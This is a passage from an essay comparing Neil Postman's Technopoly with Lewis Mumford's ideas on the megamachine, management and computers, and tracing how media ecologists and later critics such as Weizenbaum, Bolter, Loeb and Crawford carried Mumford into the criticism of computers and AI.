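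Postman and Mumford disagree more deeply about Marx's view of technology. Postman quotes with approval Marx's remark that the hand-loom gives you a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill one with the industrial capitalist, and takes Marx to have understood that technologies create the ways in which people perceive reality. Mumford, near the start of the first volume of *The Myth of the Machine*, says that Marx was wrong to give the instruments of production the "central place and directive function" in human development. Mumford thought ritual, art, poetry and religion were as essential to people as their daily bread.

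Postman valued those things as highly as Mumford did, and they come first in the societies Postman calls tool-using cultures. In Postman's history, beliefs mostly shape tools before the seventeenth century, and tools increasingly shape beliefs afterwards. Mumford would have objected less to the earlier part of that history than to the later part.

### Management as a machine made of people

Postman comes nearest to the megamachine in the chapter "Invisible Technologies", which does not mention Mumford. He argues there that language, the number zero, intelligence tests, opinion polls and management are all technologies, although none of them looks like one. Mumford had called bureaucracy an "invisible machine", but Postman links his own idea to Rudyard Kipling's phrase "technologies in repose".

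Much of the chapter is about measuring people. Postman repeats the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's objections that intelligence testers treat an abstract word as if it named a thing in the brain, rank everyone on a single scale, and forget that they chose the definition themselves. Postman compares this to deciding that beauty is the size of a woman's breasts and then measuring it objectively. He describes a two-day meeting at which American congressmen discussed the country's future with ten consultants, eight of whom were pollsters. He says the congressmen set aside their own experience and were inclined to follow the trends.

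Postman then defines management as a system of power and control that uses knowledge, a hierarchy of abilities and a flow of information up and down. He says it came from the United States Military Academy at West Point, though most people assume that business invented it. Sylvanus Thayer, who became superintendent there in 1817, gave cadets numerical marks and divided the academy into two hierarchies that sent written reports up to a central office. He ran the academy through paperwork and seldom gave orders in person.

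Two of his cadets applied his method elsewhere. In 1832 Daniel Tyler timed the work at the Springfield Armory, set a norm for every job and had workers watched to see whether they met it. Productivity rose sharply and costs fell. In 1839 George Whistler organised the Western Railroad into a central office with regional and local managers below it. American businesses began to copy these methods, and Postman concludes that "management invented modern business".

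This is close to Mumford's account of Egypt. In both, a hierarchy and a system of writing let a few people direct many others at a distance, each with a narrow task. Both also have a military side, since Mumford thought the army probably became a human machine before the labour force did. But Mumford's officials use writing mainly to carry a king's orders down, while Thayer's reports also carry measurements up, and his system needs no god-king to make people obey.

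Postman's source, however, was Keith Hoskin and Richard Macve's 1988 article on West Point and the origins of accountability, and he says in a note that he is "especially indebted" to them. He also repeats their view that management appeared in the United States "out of the blue", which is hard to reconcile with Mumford. If scribes and gang bosses already ran a workforce by written instruction at Giza, Thayer contributed a new way of measuring people within a very old kind of organisation.

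Postman had some of the material for this objection in an earlier chapter, where he says that bureaucracy goes back five thousand years and that nobody could have built the pyramids without experts. He calls modern psychiatrists, sociologists and statisticians "priest-experts" whose god speaks of efficiency. Mumford had likewise compared the Pentagon's scientists, game theorists and computers with the priests who read animal entrails for a king, and did not think them notably more reliable than the priests. The likeness is striking, but nothing in the chapter shows that Postman borrowed from Mumford. His authorities on bureaucracy are James Beniger, Max Weber, Alexis de Tocqueville and C. S. Lewis.

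### Ellul, Innis, McLuhan and Huxley

The index of *Technopoly*, which gives Mumford and McLuhan six references each and Jacques Ellul one, is a poor guide to influence. Ellul was a French sociologist who argued in *The Technological Society* that technique, meaning any efficient method as well as any machine, had become a force that people no longer directed. Postman lists that book, another by Ellul and a collection of essays about him, but only one book by Mumford. He defines technopoly as the submission of cultural life to "the sovereignty of technique and technology", and he warns that a technique tends to become autonomous. Both statements are closer to Ellul than to anything Postman credits to Mumford, though he does not cite Ellul for either.

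Postman says that ideological bias is what McLuhan meant by "the medium is the message". He credits the Canadian historian Harold Innis with the idea of "knowledge monopolies", the power people gain by controlling how an important technology works. His example is schoolteachers, whose position depended on print and who were losing it to television. Mumford's secretive priests would have been a good example too, but Postman doesn't use them here. The bibliography lists no book by McLuhan or Innis, which is another reason not to judge influence by such lists.

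Postman took his account of how technopoly wins from Aldous Huxley. He says it eliminates alternatives "in precisely the way" Huxley described in *Brave New World*. "Precisely" is a little too strong, since Huxley's rulers breed and condition their subjects. But Huxley's influence explains why Postman's technopoly needs neither a king nor a police force, an idea he could not have taken from Mumford's account of the pyramids.

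Even on medieval machinery, which is central to Mumford's eotechnic phase, Postman refers readers to other authors. His notes recommend Jean Gimpel's *The Medieval Machine* and cite White on the stirrup. He had *Technics and Civilization* available but chose newer, more specialised books, as a careful writer might when the alternative was a general history nearly sixty years old.

### Organic life or a new curriculum

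Mumford wanted people to judge technology by the needs of living things. Geselbracht's *Recovering the New World Dream* quotes his 1968 call to return to "the healing order of nature, modified by human design". In his 1964 essay, Mumford put this in political terms, arguing that democracy places what all people have in common above the claims of any organisation and gives final authority to the whole instead of a part. His remedy would therefore change how people build cities, organise work and give birth.

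Postman begins with the individual, who should become a "loving resistance fighter". Loving means staying attached to the stories and symbols that once made the United States a hope to others. He notes that the Chinese students in Tiananmen Square built a model of the Statue of Liberty. Resistance fighters ignore a poll unless they know what the pollsters asked and why, refuse to make efficiency the main aim of human relations, and do not treat old people as irrelevant. They also keep enough distance from every technology that it always seems a little strange.

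For the culture as a whole, Postman proposes a new school curriculum, though he accepts that laws and political action may help. He also accepts that schools cannot put religion back at the centre of learning, so he would organise teaching around "the ascent of humanity", a theme he takes from Jacob Bronowski's *The Ascent of Man*. Teachers would present every subject as history. Students would also take courses in the philosophy of science, semantics and comparative religion, and study the art of the past. The history of technology would show them how "our technics" relate to their social and mental worlds, which is also a good short description of Mumford's subject.

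Postman does not deal with two difficulties here. In the chapter on invisible technologies, he suspects that the college course exists for administrative convenience, which he says would make it "fraudulent", but three chapters later he proposes several new courses. He also wants resistance fighters to be suspicious of the idea of progress, yet he builds their education on a story of "astonishing and repeated victories".

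Mumford would have agreed with Postman that people need history. Halton quotes him as saying in 1972 that humanity would recover its heritage by cultivating "the historic inner spaces of the human mind" rather than by exploring outer space. But Mumford described his own major books as attempts to understand the "repeated miscarriages of mind" that had limited every civilisation. A curriculum based on those books would have included much more about these failures than Postman's does.

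## How did media ecology carry Mumford into the criticism of computers and AI?

Media ecologists came to count Mumford among their founders, but they did little to carry his ideas into the criticism of computers. In the chapter of *Technopoly* on computers, Postman never mentions Mumford. He relies on Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Jay David Bolter, a classicist who turned to the study of new media, both of whom had drawn on Mumford. Later critics of digital technology mostly drew on Mumford directly.

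### How Mumford entered the field

According to Strate, the first major survey of the field was William Kuhns's *The Post-Industrial Prophets* (1971). Kuhns discussed seven thinkers: Mumford, Ellul and the architectural historian Siegfried Giedion on technology, Innis and McLuhan on media, and Buckminster Fuller and Norbert Wiener on systems. He did not use the term "media ecology", but he discussed Mumford alongside McLuhan and Wiener. Wiener was a mathematician who studied control and communication in machines and animals, and Mumford and Postman both cite him on computers.

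Mumford seems to have been less prominent in some of the teaching at New York University. Sternberg's *The Yin and Yang of Media Ecology* (2002) describes an unpublished 1979 manuscript by Christine Nystrom that teachers there sometimes gave to communication students. Nystrom names fifteen scholars who thought that meaning is shaped most by the aspects of language, situations and technology that people are least conscious of. The list includes McLuhan, Innis and Ong but not Mumford. She says she is naming "only a few", so his omission is weak evidence.

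Postman may also have absorbed some of Mumford's ideas indirectly, since Strate finds Mumford's influence in both McLuhan and Innis. James Carey, an American communication scholar, argued in his 1981 essay *McLuhan and Mumford* that McLuhan had adopted Mumford's early hopes for electricity, which Mumford later gave up. By 1970 Mumford was criticising McLuhan in print.

McLuhan replied in an essay, quoted in McLuhan's New Sciences (2025), that Mumford was "a visually-oriented man" who did not realise how much sight had shaped his thinking. McLuhan added that Mumford had discovered that the megamachine "contains no message; it is the message". This version leaves out the king who gives orders and the workers who might refuse them, the part of the idea that Mumford cared about most.

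Most of the work that made Mumford a founding figure of media ecology came after *Technopoly*. Strate and Casey Man Kong Lum published "Lewis Mumford and the Ecology of Technics" in 2000, as part of an effort to trace the field's intellectual roots. In 2002 Sternberg placed Mumford and Postman in a New York school of media ecology. Lum's 2006 anthology, which the Media Ecology Association's *Media Ecology 101* (2019) recommends to beginners, treats Mumford as one of the field's key figures.

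### Whether "ecology" still meant nature

Stephens (2014), in *Toward a More Substantive Media Ecology*, argues that Postman turned the word "ecology" into a metaphor. In a 2000 speech, Postman compared a medium to the substance in a Petri dish, saying that a human culture grows in a technology as a culture of bacteria grows in that substance. He said that people live in two environments, a natural one of air, trees, rivers and caterpillars, and a media environment of language, numbers, images and machinery. Stephens objects that this separates media from the physical world and leaves out the damage people do to that world when they make, power and throw away media devices.

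Other scholars had blamed McLuhan for the metaphor. Stephens thinks Postman deserves more of the blame, and points out that in 1969 Postman called a "badly polluted semantic environment" the most immediate danger to human survival.

Compared with Mumford's approach, Postman's division between two environments seems to lose something. Mumford defined his phases partly by their fuels and materials, and he described the mines and slums of the coal age as closely as its ideas. A historian following Mumford would ask where a television's metals and electricity came from, as well as how its programmes affected public debate, but Postman seldom asks the first question. He could fairly have answered that nobody can study everything and that he had chosen to study symbols. Still, his division makes it easy to forget that messages depend on physical things such as power stations. Stephens notes that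 Strate, a former student of Postman, has since described the field's subject as a "single, indivisible ecology", but thinks Strate sometimes slips back into the older division.

### Postman's chapter on computers

In this chapter Postman tries to identify the ideas that people absorb from computers without noticing. He admits that this is hard because people use computers for almost anything, from designing water slides to finding a word in the Bible, whereas doctors use a stethoscope for one job.

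Postman argues that the most important of these ideas is that people are "information processors" and nature is information for them to process. He takes it from Bolter's *Turing's Man* (1984) and describes how a harmless comparison becomes a doctrine. People first say that humans resemble machines in some respects, then that humans are little more than machines, and finally that machines are human. His example is John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and said that his thermostat had three beliefs: that the room was too hot, that it was too cold, and that it was just right. Postman replies that McCarthy has redefined "belief" to mean only what a thing does.

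Everyday language makes the same change less openly. In November 1988 a program spread through ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, and disrupted about six thousand computers. Newspapers called it a virus and wrote about infection, quarantine and vaccines. Postman thought these words mattered because people who can imagine a computer falling ill can also imagine it recovering, thinking clearly and making decisions, and then no human being has to answer for those decisions.

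Postman calls this an "agentic shift", a phrase he borrowed from Milgram, whose subjects had obeyed an experimenter. He widened the idea to cover cases where nobody gives an order. For example, when a bank teller cannot tell a customer how much money is in an account, the teller says that the computers are down, and the customer gathers that nobody at the bank is responsible.

One of Postman's examples is Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. Postman suggests that Eichmann might never have had to answer for his actions if he could have said that computers had directed them. The example weakens Postman's point, because Eichmann did claim that he had only followed orders, and an Israeli court convicted him anyway.

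Postman writes better about the office. When he became an administrator late in his career, he was amazed at how obediently people accepted any explanation that began with "The computer shows". He thought the phrase worked like "It is God's will". He admits using it himself when cornered, and says that nobody ever answered, "Garbage in, garbage out." Nobody asked who had supplied the data, or for what purpose. One professor's memories are weak evidence about a whole culture, but the situation is easy to recognise.

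Postman also thought that computers protected institutions from change. The sociologist David Riesman had called the printing press "the gunpowder of the mind", and Postman called the computer the mind's talcum powder. A university that automates its paperwork, for example, may run more smoothly without anyone asking whether the paperwork is necessary.

Postman overreaches when he says that computers are "useless" against war, hunger and crime because these problems do not come from a lack of information. A lack of information is rarely the only reason people starve, but a relief agency that doesn't know where a harvest has failed may send food to the wrong place.

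### Weizenbaum and Bolter as intermediaries

Postman calls Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) "great and indispensable". Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) recounts that Weizenbaum's family fled Nazi Germany when he was thirteen and that he worked as a programmer for General Electric. In 1966 he published the chatbot ELIZA, which turned a user's statements into questions, roughly as a therapist might. Some users refused to believe they were talking to a machine, which helped turn him into a critic of his own field.

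Joseph Weizenbaum knew Mumford and corresponded with him, and he discusses Mumford's account of the clock early in *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In a 2021 article based on Weizenbaum's letters, Loeb argues that Weizenbaum belonged to a community of critics and that historians have wrongly treated him as a lone voice.

The links from Mumford to Weizenbaum and from Weizenbaum to Postman are documented, but it is much harder to show that any particular idea passed from Mumford to Postman through Weizenbaum. Postman took from Weizenbaum the story of ELIZA, the objection that a computer should not do everything it can do, and the claim that nobody can transfer human intelligence to a machine. He also quoted Weizenbaum's remark that a revolution which changes so little in society is no revolution. That remark is close to Mumford's view that automation strengthens existing authority, but Weizenbaum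 had programmed computers for a large company and could have reached it without Mumford's help.

Bolter's debt to Mumford is more specific. He argued that each age has a "defining technology", and Strate says Bolter extended Mumford's analysis by treating the clock as an ancestor of the computer. Postman used other parts of Bolter's work, including the suggestion that the computer might become a new kind of book. He left out the clock, which is odd because he had used it in his 1990 speech about computers. In *Technopoly*, he discusses Mumford's clock on page 15, but he doesn't connect it to the computer in the chapter on computers, which starts on page 107.

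### Mumford on computers

Mumford had written about computers two decades earlier, in the second volume of *The Myth of the Machine*. Loeb quotes these passages at length, and some are milder than Mumford's reputation suggests. He thought people could use a computer well if they were able "to keep their own heads", checked the programming and kept the final decision for themselves. He cited the computer trouble during the Apollo 11 moon landing as a sign that enthusiasts overrated the machines. He called the computer a closed system and the human mind an open one, because he did not think a computer could invent a new program from scratch.

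He also praised Wiener for worrying that some technicians saw the world only as data for computers to process. Postman's complaint about information processors is very similar, but since Postman also read Wiener, the similarity does not show that he had read these pages.

Mumford expected a "Central Computer" to take the king's place. Like the eye of a sun god, it would see every secret. He imagined it taking in every action and conversation, and possibly in time every dream, which would mean "the total destruction of autonomy" as well as of privacy.

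Postman shared some of this fear. Early in *Technopoly* he says that computers have made it easier for powerful institutions to track and control ordinary people. But in the later chapter he worries mostly about officials who use computers to avoid responsibility for their decisions. If a bank refused someone a loan, Mumford would want to know how much the bank had found out about the applicant, while Postman would want to know which employee was prepared to defend the refusal. These are separate concerns, since a bank could answer one question well and the other terribly.

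### What has changed since 1992

In 1992 Postman wrote that artificial intelligence "does not and cannot" lead to a creature that understands and feels. His account of what computers were good for is now outdated. He thought of the computer as something like a new mode of transport, which moved information quickly and added little of substance, though he said this was true only "for the moment". By 2014 Stephens had observed that computers were making decisions and producing content, so it no longer made sense to treat them as passive channels between people. Mumford's claim about programs is also outdated, since AI systems now write new software on request.

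ELIZA has become a poor guide to what machines can do. Postman could show that it understood nothing by explaining that the program found a name in the user's sentence and put it after "Why are you interested in". Nobody can explain a large language model that way, because it has learned its patterns from an enormous amount of text. *The Limits of Computation* still uses ELIZA to make sense of ChatGPT, and suggests that OpenAI probably chose the chatbot format in 2022 because that format can create personas. The two systems work very differently, but their design encourages people to treat them in similar ways.

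Postman also muddled the history. He says Alan Turing proposed in 1936 that a machine which can hold a conversation is intelligent. Turing proposed the conversation test in 1950; in 1936 he described an abstract computer, now called a Turing machine. Postman calls ELIZA a Turing machine when he means a program that passes the test. ELIZA did fool some of its users, but that isn't passing the test, because Turing's judge knows that one of the two parties is a machine and tries to work out which.

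None of this settles whether machines understand. Postman defined meaning to include feelings, experiences and sensations that people sometimes cannot put into symbols. On that definition, no conversation, however good, could show that a machine understands. ChatGPT's conversational ability therefore doesn't refute his argument, but ELIZA's failures never gave it much support either. His argument depends on the premise that the mind is "biologically rooted", which he calls a plain fact and hardly defends. Someone could agree that human minds depend on biology and still ask why nothing else could support a mind.

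Weizenbaum had been more careful in 1983, when he reviewed a book about Japan's plan to build intelligent computers for The New York Review of Books. He said the plan's ambition depended on the standard used to judge it. There was not much left to do by the standards that the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had used twenty-five years earlier, but he thought the prospects were very dim if words such as "judgment" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings. Machines have since performed far better than he expected, though philosophers still disagree about whether they understand anything.

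Postman's idea of the agentic shift has held up better than his view of machines, but it needs some revision. He assumed that a person who asked enough questions could trace a computer's answer back to somebody's data and assumptions. A language model's developers often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. But somebody still decided to let the model screen job applicants or advise patients, and that person can be held responsible for the decision.

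### Who went back to Mumford

Nicholas Carr, an American writer on technology, cited Mumford and Weizenbaum on the clock in *Is Google Making Us Stupid?* (2008) to support his argument that the internet was changing how people think. Kate Crawford, in *Atlas of AI* (2021), used Mumford's idea of the megamachine to describe an industry that depends on mines, electricity and large numbers of workers. Her book restores much of the physical world that Stephens found missing from Postman's work.

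Loeb made the fullest attempt to bring the megamachine up to date. He treats Google, Facebook and Amazon as parts of it, because they record what people search for, buy and tell their friends. He thinks Mumford would have seen the personal computer as another bribe, a gadget that seems democratic while it draws its owner into the system. Once nearly everyone has accepted the bribe, Loeb argues, it becomes "megatechnic blackmail". People who dislike a social network stay on it because they are afraid of losing touch, and only some are in a position to leave.

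This improves on Mumford because it explains why people keep using products they complain about. Loeb is less convincing when he says that a president and an activist serve the megamachine equally well by using Twitter. If every use of a technology supports the system, nothing could count as evidence that people had turned the technology to their own ends.

| Writer | Use of Mumford | Route |
|---|---|---|
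| Weizenbaum (1976) | The clock | Direct, with letters between the two men |
| Bolter (1984) | The clock as ancestor of the computer | Extends Mumford's analysis |
| Postman (1992), on computers | None by name | Possibly through Weizenbaum and Bolter |
| Carr (2008) | The clock and the internet | Direct, alongside Weizenbaum |
| Loeb (2018) | The megamachine and the bribe | Direct; mentions technopoly as a similar idea |
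| Crawford (2021) | The megamachine and AI | Direct |

No one in the table needed Postman to find Mumford, except possibly Strate. He studied with Postman before he wrote about Mumford, but he could just as easily have found Mumford's work elsewhere. Even in 2025, Front Porch Republic turned to Weizenbaum for its warning about chatbots.

### The charge of determinism

Critics often accuse writers like these of technological determinism, the view that technology determines how people live. Media ecologists have sometimes invited the charge. Strate quotes Paul Levinson's description of the field as explaining "how media determine the thoughts and actions of people and society".

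One of the more serious replies came from Henry Perkinson, Postman's colleague at New York University, who thought Postman was too pessimistic and gave people too little credit. Following Karl Popper, he argued that people improve their situation by criticising it, which lets them find and correct their errors. On this view, a customer with the wrong bank balance complains, a programmer finds the fault, and the system gets better.

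That is a good answer when the fault is visible and there is somebody to complain to. Perkinson's customer, for example, needs a bank employee who doesn't blame the computer. The answer is weaker in the cases that troubled Postman most, where the system does exactly what its owners want and nobody will admit to having chosen it.

Mumford is less open to the charge than Postman. Sachs's *Back to the Neotechnic Future* stages an online chat in which Mumford's ghost answers a question about the internet's democratic promise. The ghost says that gains in technics "are never registered automatically in society" and need equally skilful inventions in politics. Mumford also said that the future he feared from computers was possible but "not determined", and he attributed the megamachine's power to what people believed and were willing to accept.

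Postman could make a similar defence, because the agentic shift makes sense only if people remain responsible for what they do with machines. He complains that "We use the computer to calculate" has come to mean "The computer calculates". Yet he also writes that the computer "argues", "compels respect" and "claims sovereignty" over human experience. Each time, he leaves out the people who built, sold or bought the machine, whom a critic would need to question.
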